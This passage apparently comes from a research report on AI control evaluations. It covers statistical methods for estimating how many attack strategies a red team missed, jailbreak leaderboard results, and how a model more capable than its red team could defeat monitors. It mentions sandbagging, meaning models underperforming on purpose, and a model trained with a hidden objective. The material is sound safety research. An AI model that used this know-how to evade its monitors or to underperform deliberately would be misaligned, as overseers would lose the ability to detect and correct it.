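The limit also applies only to this way of searching. Even if the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample of all the possible ones, the rule of three would allow up to 0.3% of the whole set to work, which could be 300,000 attacks or more out of hundreds of millions. An expert doesn't draw at random and can find many more. In FAR.AI's tests on Gemini, random search found 18 universal jailbreaks, while the expert's smaller set yielded 231. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), accordingly says that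 an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak "in this way", if one exists.

The scoring could also have hidden some successes. FAR.AI checked its automated scorer against human reviewers and found that it missed 23.6% of true successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates held throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the 75% threshold. In biology the scorer missed 33% of true successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. This may partly explain why the search found nothing in biology, although the providers' own filters also blocked most biology requests that FAR.AI sent without any attack. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the scoring errors don't affect the comparison between models. But the human reviewers found no successes in their samples from earlier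 Claude and GPT models, so they couldn't measure the scorer's miss rate for those models.

Still, this clean result is much better evidence than a search that finds nothing anywhere, because the same attacks broke two other leading models hundreds of times. Those models serve as a kind of positive control. FAR.AI therefore has good grounds for saying that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to break with known techniques than the other two. It has much weaker grounds for saying how well they would resist a skilled attacker with new ideas, because the search has been shown to find weaknesses only in poorly defended models. FAR.AI itself says that the result does not certify them as secure. Five days after the launch, its chief executive co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which says that researchers consistently find ways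 round the safeguards of leading models.

A red team in a control evaluation could also report how much effort its search took, perhaps in working hours. The number would mean something different than it does for jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker can try hundreds of attacks and lose little more than money, while a model inside a company risks discovery each time it tries one. But the model might think of a good attack without trying any, and then the red team's effort wouldn't indicate how hard the attack was for the model to find.

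### Snapshot or limited claim?

Drawing on a December 2024 workshop, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. CSET recommends treating the result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, though people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. It also argues that red teaming of language models, as currently practised, can't quantify risk.

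Kaur thinks this kind of criticism can go too far. Zero harms in 520 independent prompts supports a claim that the harm rate is below 0.57% for prompts like those, with 95% confidence. Anyone who disputes this has to say what is wrong with the sample or the scoring. Kaur also finds that a clean result can carry more evidence than a result with one failure. For distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 prompts with one harm.

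This comparison concerns a different question from CSET's, so the two don't conflict. At those rates, we would expect about five harms from the riskier system and two or three from the safer one, so a single harm also suggests that the system is the safer one. A red team in a control evaluation isn't estimating the average rate over a fixed set of prompts. If an attack works once, the team will rerun it and may find that it works half the time. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure is strong evidence that a system can produce a harmful output, and that a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't when the harm is rare.

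For fixed tests, then, Kaur's argument is more convincing, provided the developer states the claim as narrowly as the test allows, which few do. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harms and trials. For adaptive red teams, CSET's description is closer to current practice. Developers often build reference models known to be capable of harm, but according to Kaur almost none report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that rate, a campaign that finds nothing new has some value as evidence, but nobody can estimate how much.

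CSET suggests testing an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one, a remedy close to Kaur's positive control. This would show whether the safeguards make any difference, but it would be too easy a test of the red team, since almost any team can cause harm with an unguarded model. Planted weaknesses are a better test. A developer could then report that a red team found nothing in the real protocol but found, say, nine of ten planted weaknesses in the same amount of time. Even this would measure only how well the team finds the kinds of weakness that somebody thought to plant.

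## How can the number of undiscovered attacks be estimated?

A red team's records contain evidence about what the team has missed. If nearly every attempt repeats an earlier strategy, the team has probably come close to exhausting the strategies it can think of. If new strategies keep appearing, many more are probably left. Statisticians have several ways to turn such records into an estimate, and ecologists use some of the same methods to count species.

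### Strategies that appeared once

Alan Turing worked out one of these methods while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple explanation of why it works, but Good forgot the details and the explanation is now lost, according to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*. The Good-Turing estimate is

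chance that the next attempt shows an unseen strategy ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of attempts so far and *f*₁ is the number of strategies that appeared in exactly one of them.

In a hypothetical example, a red team makes 200 attempts using 20 strategies. Six strategies appear once, four appear twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 186 attempts. The chance that the next attempt uses a new strategy is about the number of strategies seen once divided by the number of attempts, which is 6/200, or 3%.

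To see why this works, suppose each attempt has a chance *u* of using a particular strategy. The chance that *n* attempts all miss it and the next one uses it is *u*(1 − *u*)ⁿ. On average, the same strategy adds *u*(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the ratio *f*₁/*n*. These two quantities are almost equal for a rare strategy, because 1 − *u* is then close to 1. Summed over all strategies, the first is the chance that the next attempt uses a new strategy, and the second is the average Good-Turing estimate. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018) prove in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* that the estimate is too high on average, but by no more than 1/*n*. In the example, the average error is at most half a percentage point.

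When the counts are small, chance affects the estimate more than this bias does. For six strategies in 200 attempts, one of the approximate 95% confidence intervals that Chang and colleagues compare runs from about 1.1% to 6.5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however likely each strategy is, but with 200 attempts it only places the true value within about 36 percentage points of the estimate. Narrowing that to three points would take roughly 28,500 attempts.

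The 3% is a probability, and it doesn't show how many strategies are missing. Ten unseen strategies with a 0.3% chance each would produce it, and so would 3,000 with a 0.001% chance each. A related formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number by also using *f*₂, the number of strategies that appeared exactly twice:

unseen strategies ≈ [(*n* − 1)/*n*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

In the example, this gives about 4.5 unseen strategies, or 24 to 25 in all. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to gaps in the data behind machine-learning systems, describes Chao's figure as a lower bound. Any number of very rare strategies can exist without appearing in 200 attempts.

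*Blind-Spot Mass* also extends the idea from unseen cases to cases with too little data. Red teams need this because one failed attempt barely tests a strategy. Turing's method estimates the chance that the next attempt will use a strategy seen exactly once as 2*f*₂/*n*, which is 4% here. Adding the chance of an untried strategy gives about a 7% chance that the next attempt will use a strategy the team has tried once or never.

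All of this assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose the six strategies seen only once all appeared in the first 50 attempts, and the team then spent the other 150 refining one promising attack. The formula gives 3% for all 200 attempts, but 12% for the 50 in which the team was exploring. The extra attempts lowered the estimate even though the team wasn't looking for other strategies.

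### From fuzzers to users

Software testers face a similar problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. If a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, the tester needs to know how strongly that suggests the program has no crashing bugs left. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a rainforest and each path through the program's code as a species.

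In one of his examples, a fuzzer tested an image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths were left, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer would then need around 1.3 million inputs to find one more path, up from 142,000 at 12 hours. No input had caused a crash. Since any input that causes a new kind of crash would also take a new path, the estimate serves as a ceiling on the chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered crash.

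Testers had previously judged a fuzzer's progress by the time since its last discovery, but Böhme found that this measure could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier. Chao's formula was less reliable early on. Its estimate of the total number of paths the fuzzer could reach was about 6,370 at 12 hours but had settled at 5,408 after a week, by which time the fuzzer had found 5,392.

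Böhme's figures apply only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) instead estimates the risk to users, by applying the same ratio to reports from people trying out software before its release. If *n* reports include *f*₁ defects that only one person reported, then *f*₁/*n* estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a defect nobody has reported.

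The "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance 7.7%, but the estimate was at or above the truth in only 57% of the samples. A developer who needs an upper bound that holds more reliably therefore has to add a margin for sampling error, for which the paper cites existing formulas.

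The method also requires a record of every encounter, including repeats. Public bug lists usually contain one entry per defect, however many people ran into it, so nearly every defect seems to have appeared only once. A red team that lists only its distinct findings has the same problem, because *f*₁/*n* would be 100%. The team needs to log every attempt along with the strategy used.

The relevant distribution for a control evaluation is how likely the model would be to choose each strategy if it were trying to cause harm. A red team that lets the model devise the attacks may come close to this distribution if the model makes a real effort. When people devise the attacks, the 3% describes what those people are likely to think of next, but the model might think of something else on its first attempt.

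A red team may also bias the estimate by recalculating it after every attempt and stopping as soon as it looks low enough, because it will tend to stop when chance has pushed the estimate down. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this limit was also tighter than the usual one based on Good-Turing. But the guarantee covers failures that come up in expected use, so it suits accidents better than attacks by a model that chooses when to act.

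### Two teams and their overlap

A developer can also estimate the number of attack strategies by having two red teams search separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists call this capture-recapture, because they catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The formula is

total ≈ (found by the first team × found by the second team) / found by both

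Suppose a second team tests the same protocol as the team in the example and finds 15 strategies, 10 of which are among the first team's 20. The second team has then found half of the first team's strategies. If it is equally good at finding the strategies the first team missed, its 15 are half of the total, so the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain.

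From the first team's records alone, Chao's formula gives an estimated total of 24 or 25 attacks, which is no more than the two teams have already found. A second team can find attacks that the first would almost never have tried.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of this method for ordinary software. One team reviews the code and finds flaws, the developer leaves them unfixed, and a second team then looks for them. The developer of a control protocol would likewise have to delay repairs and keep the first team's results secret until the second team had finished.

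The calculation assumes that the two teams' findings are independent, so a strategy that the first team found must be no easier for the second team to find than one the first team missed. This assumption is the weak point because red teams with similar tools and training share blind spots, so their overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. If neither team can think of a certain kind of attack, the estimate leaves out that kind entirely.

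The estimate can be badly wrong even when the teams share nothing, because some strategies are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 60 strategies, 20 of them easy to find and 40 hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team will find 20 strategies and about 13 will appear on both lists, so the formula will again give a total of about 30. The estimated number of undiscovered strategies will then be three or four, when the true number is about 33.

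*HoF-Bench* (2026) shows that some flaws can be much harder to find than others. It tested whether ten AI models could rediscover 95 publicly recorded software flaws that AI systems had already found. Forty runs, four by each model, together found 84 and missed 11. If every run had had even a 10% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the other runs, they would have missed only one or two.

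The formula will also give a total that is much too high if the developer tells one team to concentrate on databases and the other on websites, because the teams will then find few of the same strategies. Chance can also change the estimate considerably when the numbers are this small. If the teams in the example had found 7 strategies in common instead of 10, the estimate would have been about 15 unfound strategies. With 13 in common, it would have been about one.

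### How long until no attack remains?

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (October 2026), Majumdar and Chavan start by assuming that a system has a fixed number of attacks, *N*, and ask how many rounds of searching and repairing it takes to remove them all. For a system that behaves partly at random, an attack can count as repaired once its success rate is below a chosen limit.

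Their theorem needs three assumptions. In every round, the testers must have at least some minimum chance *e* of finding each attack that still works. The developer must repair whatever they find before the next round, and no later change may undo a repair. Under these conditions, any particular attack survives a round with a probability of at most 1 − *e*, and survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − *e*)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks survives can't be larger than the sum of their separate chances, so

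P(any attack remains after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − *e*)ᵗ

If δ is the highest acceptable chance that an attack remains, a slightly simplified version gives the number of rounds needed:

*t* ≥ ln(*N*/δ) / *e*

With 100 attacks, a 5% chance of finding each one per round, and δ = 0.05, this comes to 153 rounds. (The unsimplified bound gives 149.) The number of attacks matters much less than how hard they are to find:

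| Attacks (*N*) | Chance of finding each per round (*e*) | Rounds for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 153 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 199 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1,521 |

If each round were a two-week red-team campaign, 153 rounds would take almost six years.

The minimum chance of discovery, *e*, is the assumption most likely to fail. It has to hold for the attack hardest to find, and even planted weaknesses can't show how hard it is to find an attack nobody has thought of. If 99 of the 100 attacks had a 5% chance of discovery per round but the last had a 0.1% chance, the last one would have an 86% chance of remaining undiscovered after all 153 rounds.

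The minimum can also fail if the testers lose interest. Majumdar and Chavan show that testers will still eventually find an attack if its chance of discovery declines slowly enough. But if the chance starts at 5% and halves every round, there is about a 90% probability that they never find it.

Repairs are easier to check. If a repair works only half the time and failed repairs do no damage, the effective chance per round is halved, and the number of rounds rises from 153 to 305. Majumdar and Chavan recommend adding harmless cases to the regression tests, because a system that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

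Some repairs block a whole family of attacks, which can save many rounds of testing. Suppose the testers come across one of 100 attacks at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack they found, repairing all 100 takes 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

### When the set of attacks keeps growing

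A model that is more capable, can work on longer tasks, or can use more tools may be able to carry out new attacks. Majumdar and Chavan extend their theorem to a set of attacks that grows without limit. They prove that each attack will eventually be repaired, as long as the testers always have some minimum chance of finding it. But there may never be a time when all the attacks have been repaired.

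A system can remain vulnerable even if every attack is eventually repaired. If one new attack becomes possible every Monday and the developer repairs it every Friday, no attack works for more than a week, but there is a working attack every Wednesday. A safety estimate concerns the best attack available now, so a later repair doesn't make the system safe on Wednesday. Some attacks may also be discovered through real incidents. The theorem applies to these discoveries as it does to any other, but they come after the harm has happened.

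*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the number of flaws in ordinary software may be unlimited, even if the software gains no new capabilities. The argument rests partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Spring concludes that there are always more vulnerabilities to find, and that developers should concentrate on repairing flaws quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack.

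If this is also true of attacks on control protocols, capture-recapture and the theorem for a fixed *N* both assume a total that doesn't exist. The Good-Turing estimate would still apply, because even infinitely many unseen strategies can have a small combined chance of appearing in the next attempt.

### What counts as one strategy?

Before counting strategies, the red team has to decide when two attempts use the same one. If it treated the six strategies that appeared once in the example as variants of the ten common ones, *f*₁ and the Good-Turing estimate would both be zero. The estimate would rise to 30% if the team instead treated every substantial change of wording as a new strategy and 60 of the 200 attempts used one that appeared only once, as might happen. Finer distinctions also mean that two teams find fewer strategies in common, which raises the capture-recapture total.

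*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts attacks on AI agents into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Against one model, its automated search succeeded at least once in every class and with more than 90% of the techniques, so the search is complete when judged by class but not when judged by technique.

Li and colleagues let the developer choose the rule for deciding which failures count as new. One of their suggestions, which would work well for control evaluations, is to count a failure as new if the repairs already in place would not prevent it. Two attacks that the same repair blocks would then count as one strategy, and the number of undiscovered strategies would roughly indicate how much repair work is left. The developer should choose the rule before the search begins, because it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that makes the estimate look good.

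### Searches that settle on a few attacks

People and programs that search for attacks learn from what they find, so their attempts are not random draws, and this can make a forecast too low. In Böhme's example, a fuzzer had run 70.5% of the statements in the image library's code after ten minutes. A formula from ecology predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's use of earlier results to choose later inputs. A red team could make a similar jump if one insight into how the monitor works led to a dozen new strategies, and a low Good-Turing estimate the day before would not have predicted it.

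*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that account for it. The bias may matter little in long fuzzing runs, since the ordinary estimates became more accurate as inputs accumulated in Böhme's earlier experiments. But those runs involved many millions of inputs, far more than the number of attempts a red team usually makes.

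Learning can also make a search too narrow, because a program rewarded for successful attacks can earn that reward by repeating what has worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison between an automated search that only refined earlier successes and one that only explored. The refining search had the higher success rate, 45.5% against 40%, but it found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81. In Damianakis and Psounis's own tests against one model, none of the methods compared with AUTOPI succeeded with more than 65% of the techniques in the classification. That comparison somewhat favours AUTOPI, because it works through the same classification used for scoring. Both sets of results concern outsiders attacking an AI agent, but an automated red team in a control evaluation could narrow its search in the same way if it were rewarded only for a high success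 rate.

When a red team searches narrowly, its record looks more complete than it is. The team keeps repeating a few strategies, so not many appear only once, and the Good-Turing estimate falls. Two teams that search in the same narrow way will find mostly the same strategies, which lowers the capture-recapture estimate of the total. The strategies they neglect may have almost no chance of being discovered in each round, in which case the coverage theorem gives no useful limit.

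Using different kinds of searcher helps somewhat. In *HoF-Bench*, four runs by the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and one run by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66, compared with $128 for the four runs by the best model.

Bubeck and colleagues developed an algorithm for dividing effort among several searchers. Their motivation was power grids, where operators have a few minutes to work out which possible faults could cause a blackout, and any one method of generating candidates usually finds only a few of the dangerous ones. The algorithm keeps a Good-Turing estimate for each searcher, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and gives the next attempt to the searcher with the highest total. If one red team has 6 strategies seen exactly once after 200 attempts, and another has 5 after 50, their estimates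 are 3% and 10%, so the second team should get more of the time. The proof that this division is close to the best possible requires strict conditions, including that no two searchers can find the same thing, but the algorithm also worked well in simulations where those conditions did not hold.

### The missing strategy may be the worst

A small chance of seeing a new strategy does not mean that the search error is small, because the Good-Turing estimate weights a strategy by how likely the red team is to try it, regardless of how well it works. Suppose an unseen strategy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any attempt but causes harm in 40% of the runs that use it. A red team making 200 attempts would miss it 98% of the time, and it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next attempt reveals a new strategy. Yet if the model could find this strategy, the true worst-case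 safety would be at most 60%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge the same limit in their method, which counts a crash on the sign-in screen and a cosmetic glitch equally. They suggest weighting defects by severity, which would help with defects that testers have seen, but nobody knows the severity of undiscovered ones.

There is some evidence that severe flaws are easier to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that different people rediscovered severe vulnerabilities more often than other vulnerabilities. But severe vulnerabilities also earn larger rewards, so people may just look harder for them. A red team has a similar reason to look for the most damaging strategies first, so the ones it misses may well be milder on average, though the worst of them may still be much more damaging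 than that average.

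## How much protection do conservative assumptions give?

A red team can't measure how damaging the attacks it has missed would be, so developers often try to compensate for them with conservative assumptions. They choose these assumptions so that, if one is wrong, the real risk is lower than the estimate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly describe conservatism as deliberately choosing an estimate that is more likely to overstate a risk than understate it.

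Developers can make a control evaluation conservative in four main ways, which protect against different errors. They can assume that the model attacks, give the red team at least the adversary's knowledge, time and access, test safeguards no stronger than the deployed ones, and require the estimated risk to be well below the level they accept.

### Assuming that the model attacks

This assumption covers uncertainty about the model's motives. The risk in a single run is

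risk per run = chance that the model attacks × success rate of the attack it chooses

and the evaluators set the first factor to one. If the model would really attack in only one run in a hundred, a 3% success rate would mean harm in 0.03% of runs. Even an undiscovered attack with a 12% success rate would then cause harm in only 0.12% of runs. The assumption can therefore outweigh a large search error, but a developer can't count on this without knowing how often the model would attack. If the model attacks whenever it can, the assumption is simply true and gives no protection.

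An assumption can also be conservative for one purpose and optimistic for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on judging self-driving cars by their driving record, warns that people are likely to overlook this. A model that attacks in every run does the most harm if the safeguards fail, but it also gives the monitor the most chances to catch it. Suppose the monitor catches 20% of attempts. If the model attacks 20 times, the monitor has a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If the model waits for one good opportunity, that chance is only 20%. A developer estimating how soon staff would notice a misbehaving model should therefore assume that it attacks rarely.

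### Giving the red team an advantage

Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams extra advantages because a real adversary may put in much more effort than a company's testers. When testing safeguards against misuse, the company could tell the red team everything about them or loosen the thresholds at which they respond. Shah and colleagues also want the red team to be separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. The red team could be experts within the company or an outside partner.

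Extra knowledge and a separate team both reduce search error. A team that already knows the protocol's rules doesn't have to spend weeks working them out, so it can try more strategies. Access can matter a lot. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked several teams to audit it. The teams that found the objective relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

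In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) have the developer defend the claim that its red team has an advantage over the adversary. The hypothetical developer relies on safeguards to stop users from causing large-scale harm with the help of its AI assistant. The adversary is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer claims that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices and have competitive resources and strong incentives.

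The evidence for this claim concerns hiring, pay and access. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the others. It also runs a public competition that pays only for results. Contractors should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder would gain from a launch. The red team can use any resource a novice could and knows at least as much about the safeguards. It can also start with the easiest harmful requests, while a real novice would need the answers in a useful order.

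The developer then uses the red team's speed to estimate the risk. It measures how long red-teamers take to get useful answers, and adds this delay to the time that a novice would need with an unprotected assistant. The expected harm per year is

expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The safeguards lower the average chance of success because they delay novices, who will spend only a limited time on an attempt. If red-teamers are faster than novices, the developer will underestimate this delay and overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

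But the claim about competence is about averages, and only one person has to find a new attack. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 5% chance of finding a particular attack, while each of 10,000 novices has a 0.1% chance. If they search independently, there is a 36% chance that all the red-teamers will miss it, but almost no chance that all the novices will. Whoever finds it can then tell the others. Clymer and colleagues recognise that people may find and share attacks after launch, so the developer they describe keeps testing during deployment.

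### Testing safeguards no stronger than the deployed ones

Attack success rates measured against strong safeguards may underestimate the rates against weaker ones. If the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, differences between the test and deployment can only make the estimate too pessimistic.

It isn't always obvious whether the tested or the deployed safeguards are stronger. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the deployed safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. In the test, it also updates the safeguards whenever a red-teamer has obtained answers to three requests. The developer calls this change conservative, even though it seems to make the tested safeguards stronger, because experts judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. Without the extra updates, a red-teamer with a working attack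 could get through the whole set of requests in one day.

If the experts were wrong and a novice could use 30 answers a day, the assumption would be optimistic. The tested safeguards would adapt after three answers, while the deployed ones might allow all 30 before the next update.

Loosening a threshold is a clearer case. Suppose the deployed monitor flags the most suspicious 3% of actions, but the tested one flags only the most suspicious 1%. An attack should then succeed at least as often in the test as it would in deployment. The looser threshold may also partly make up for the red team's failure to find the best attacks, because a mediocre attack can succeed as often against the looser monitor as a skilful one would against the stricter monitor. But it doesn't make up for missing an attack through a route that the monitor doesn't check at all.

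### Leaving a safety margin

A safety margin can absorb an error from any source, as long as the error is smaller than the margin. In the earlier example, the accepted risk was 5%, so the system passed at 3% and failed once the red team found the 12% attack.

The margin at 3% was two percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the 3% attack ran up to about 4.9%. Sampling error alone could therefore have used up nearly all of the margin, leaving almost no room for an undiscovered attack.

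Suppose the developer had required a fivefold margin, so that the measured success rate could be at most a fifth of the accepted risk:

highest rate allowed = accepted risk / required margin = 5% / 5 = 1%

The developer would then have refused clearance at 3%, before anyone knew about the 12% attack. Even a twofold margin would have been enough, because it would have set the limit at 2.5%.

A system that passed with a 1% attack success rate could withstand a fourfold increase like the one in the example, which would raise the rate only to 4%. But the success rate of a missed attack may not be proportional to that of the best known one. If the red team has overlooked a whole class of attacks, the best of them might succeed in 40% of runs, whether the known attacks succeed in 3% or 0.3%. A fivefold margin would be too small in either case.

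A strict limit also requires more testing. To be 95% confident that an attack's true success rate is at most 1%, a red team that runs the attack 500 times can see it succeed no more than once. This cap on observed successes accounts for sampling error, but it leaves no margin for undiscovered attacks unless the accepted risk is higher than 1%.

A developer also needs a reason for choosing a particular limit. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the misuse safety case, explains that developers can make more transparent decisions if they can link thresholds on test results to a given level of risk. The margin should ideally depend on how far similar estimates have fallen in the past, so a factor of five is only an illustration.

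### What extra time and access can't guarantee

Extra time and access help a red team develop its ideas, but they don't guarantee that it will think of a new kind of attack. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit in stress tests of alignment plans, where a red team tries to disprove the assumptions behind a plan. The team may miss a failure because nobody knows the method of attack that would reveal it, so Shah and colleagues consider these tests better at establishing vulnerabilities than at providing guarantees.

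Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they estimate accident risk. They identify events that could trigger an accident, trace what might follow, and estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, found that the predicted losses were significantly too low compared with the historical record. They argue that failures that spread through connected systems are hard to capture even with the best analysis. Using more pessimistic figures for the scenarios engineers identified does not account for the ones they missed.

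### When the model is more capable than the red team

The claim about the red team's competence is harder to defend in a control evaluation than in a test against misuse. A developer can hire people better than novices at evading safeguards, but it may not be able to hire anyone better at it than its newest model.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how the success of an attack depends on the gap in capability between attacker and target. Both were language models, and the attackers tried to get the targets to comply with harmful requests. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 models to use as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with 29 targets.

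The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. Each pair was scored on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and Panfilov and colleagues used the result of the most successful method. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

gap = ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)]

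The gap is zero if the attacker and the target score the same and negative if the target scores higher. For most targets, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve, falling steeply once the target became more capable than the attacker. When the gap was below −3.5, the success rate never exceeded 20%.

Panfilov and colleagues used these results to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They assumed that a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and used the median curve for their targets:

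ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where *s* is the success rate. According to this formula, the human would succeed with about 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that scores the same as the human, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

The forecast is rough, partly because the four methods don't cover everything people try. They can apply what they learn from one request to the next, and have found some strategies that automated methods don't discover on their own. A model's test score is also an imperfect measure of how well it attacks or resists attacks. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores suggested, possibly because of their safety training.

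Training can also make a model a much better attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for red-teaming. OpenAI tested it on a 2025 set of challenges in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads. The model had a substantially higher average success rate than human red-teamers, so an estimate based only on the human attempts would have made the tested systems look safer than they were.

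In a control evaluation, the red team attacks in place of the model, and the monitor is one of its targets. If the red team is less capable than the model, it will probably find weaker attacks, and the safety estimate will be too high. Suppose the median curve applied here, and the monitor scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, the red team 70% and the model 90%. The red team would succeed about 15% of the time and the model about 65%. These figures come from a different kind of attack, so they illustrate only the direction of the error. Repeating the evaluation after switching to a stronger model might not reveal the added risk, because the red team would be no better than before.

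The developer can close the gap by using the model itself to search for attacks, but the result depends on whether the model makes a real effort. Panfilov and colleagues expect automated red-teaming to become more important as the gap widens, which also makes it more important to detect models that deliberately underperform. In the misuse safety case, the developer can argue that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to fake good behaviour so that it can help novices later. The developer can't make this argument in a control evaluation, because the testers assume that the model wants to cause harm.

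### The cost of false alarms

Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can be so conservative that they risk "crying wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily. They want researchers to develop evaluations that are reliable without being highly conservative.

A strict rule can block many acceptable deployments for each dangerous one it prevents. Suppose ten systems each have a measured attack success rate of 3%, but two of them also have an undiscovered attack that succeeds in more than 5% of runs. If the accepted risk is 5%, a fivefold margin would treat each 3% as 15% and block all ten systems, including the eight that are safe enough. Blocking all ten would be worthwhile if deploying an unsafe system were more than four times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is likely if the system could cause a disaster, but less likely if its mistakes are easy to undo.

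Regulators face the same choice with health risks. In *Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser compare two sets of assumptions, one giving a risk of one cancer case per 100,000 people and the other a risk of one per 10,000. They say that most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* says that analysts recognise the social costs of false alarms but worry more about wrongly assuring people that something is safe. It adds that cautious estimates reduce risks to health but also lead to overinvestment in controlling risks.

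The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by UK nuclear operators, warns that over-conservatism "can be the enemy of safety". A safety case that exaggerates the risk of an accident may require extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to more radiation, or it may delay the dismantling of a hazardous facility.

The guide describes a site that overestimated the radiation from nuclear fuel on a ramp. The operators installed a system to keep the door to the area locked while fuel was there. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because there was too little radiation to trigger the lock or harm anyone. The guide warns that such overestimates can discredit the whole process of making safety cases. In AI control, excessive caution could also lead a developer to reject a new protocol and keep using an older, less safe one.

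### Combining several conservative assumptions

Assumptions that each seem reasonable can produce an extreme result together. If an estimate multiplies three quantities, and analysts set each ten times too high, the result will be 1,000 times too high. The Safety Case Forum says people often fail to appreciate this effect.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) analyses estimates that use a high percentile for every uncertain input. Several independent inputs are unlikely to all be that high at once, so the combined estimate is at a higher percentile than any of its inputs. For three inputs with lognormal distributions (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale) and equal spreads, using the 95th percentile for each puts the result at about the 99.8th percentile.

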